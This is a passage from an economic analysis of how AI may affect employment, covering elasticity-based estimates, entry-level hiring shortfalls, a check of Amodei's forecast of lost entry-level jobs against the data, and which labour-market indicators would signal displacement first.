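Current data are weak evidence about the developers' claim, which concerns an economy in which AI does nearly all computer-based work, because AI now saves workers only about 2 percent of their time. The simple formula for employment in an occupation depends on the share of work AI does and on the price elasticity of demand. When AI does 2 percent of the work, employment is 1 percent lower than before if the elasticity is 0.5, and 2 percent higher if it is 2. No existing survey can reliably detect a difference that small among all the other changes in an occupation. When AI does 90 percent of the work, the occupation has a third of its original workers if the elasticity is 0.5, and ten times as many if it is 2.

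Even a clear finding that AI has increased employment would not show that it will keep doing so. A study of bank tellers in 2005, for example, would have found no sign of the later fall in teller jobs.

The current figures are better evidence of how firms respond to AI. Employers seem to cut hiring before they lay anyone off, and beginners seem to lose out before experienced staff. This matters for the fourth premise, that displaced people don't soon find other work, because a young person who has not yet specialised can usually change direction more easily than a 50-year-old who has lost a job. Hiring fewer beginners also leaves fewer experienced workers later.

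Amodei suggested that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. The largest estimate of the shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent, and it grew by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36 percent in May 2030, when the five years end. A straight line is a poor forecast for a technology that improves this quickly, and the ADP figures may exaggerate the gap or attribute too much of it to AI. But even on this evidence, the most favourable to Amodei, the shortfall would have to grow faster to reach half by then.

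### Which figures would change first

Freelance work can respond fastest to AI, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Other research it describes found a sharp fall in demand for writing and translation, but a 24 percent rise in demand for machine-learning programming. These markets are small and provide little evidence about employees, but they can show which tasks clients are willing to hand to AI.

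Hiring of young people in exposed occupations should change next, and may already have. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors now update their figures every month. The same gap among workers in their thirties and forties would be a stronger sign, because it would mean employers no longer needed experienced people to do what AI could not.

Layoffs would come later, and the official figures might not show them clearly at first. If each displaced person takes two years to find work, unemployment passes 10 percent when employers displace 5 million people a year. If all of that displacement came through layoffs, it would add about 420,000 layoffs a month to the present 1.6 million and raise the monthly layoff rate from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. If everyone laid off filed for benefits, weekly claims would rise by about 96,000 to roughly 290,000, well above the 2023 peak. If only half filed, claims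 would be about 240,000, within the range of the past few years. If employers instead reduced staff by not replacing people who leave, claims would not rise at all.

How long former office workers stay out of work could therefore matter more than the number of layoffs. If that time grew from a few months to a year or more, unemployment could rise sharply even if layoffs stayed close to their present level. Pay for new employees in exposed occupations should also fall if fewer firms want to hire them. The ADP data show no such fall in base pay so far, but base pay for existing staff is slow to change.

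The employment rate of people of prime working age is the best single check on all of these, because retirement affects it much less than the rate for all adults. The prime-age rate is still close to its highest in decades. In an ordinary recession, it falls together with output. If it fell for several quarters while output kept growing quickly, that would be much harder to explain without AI, and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would produce that pattern.
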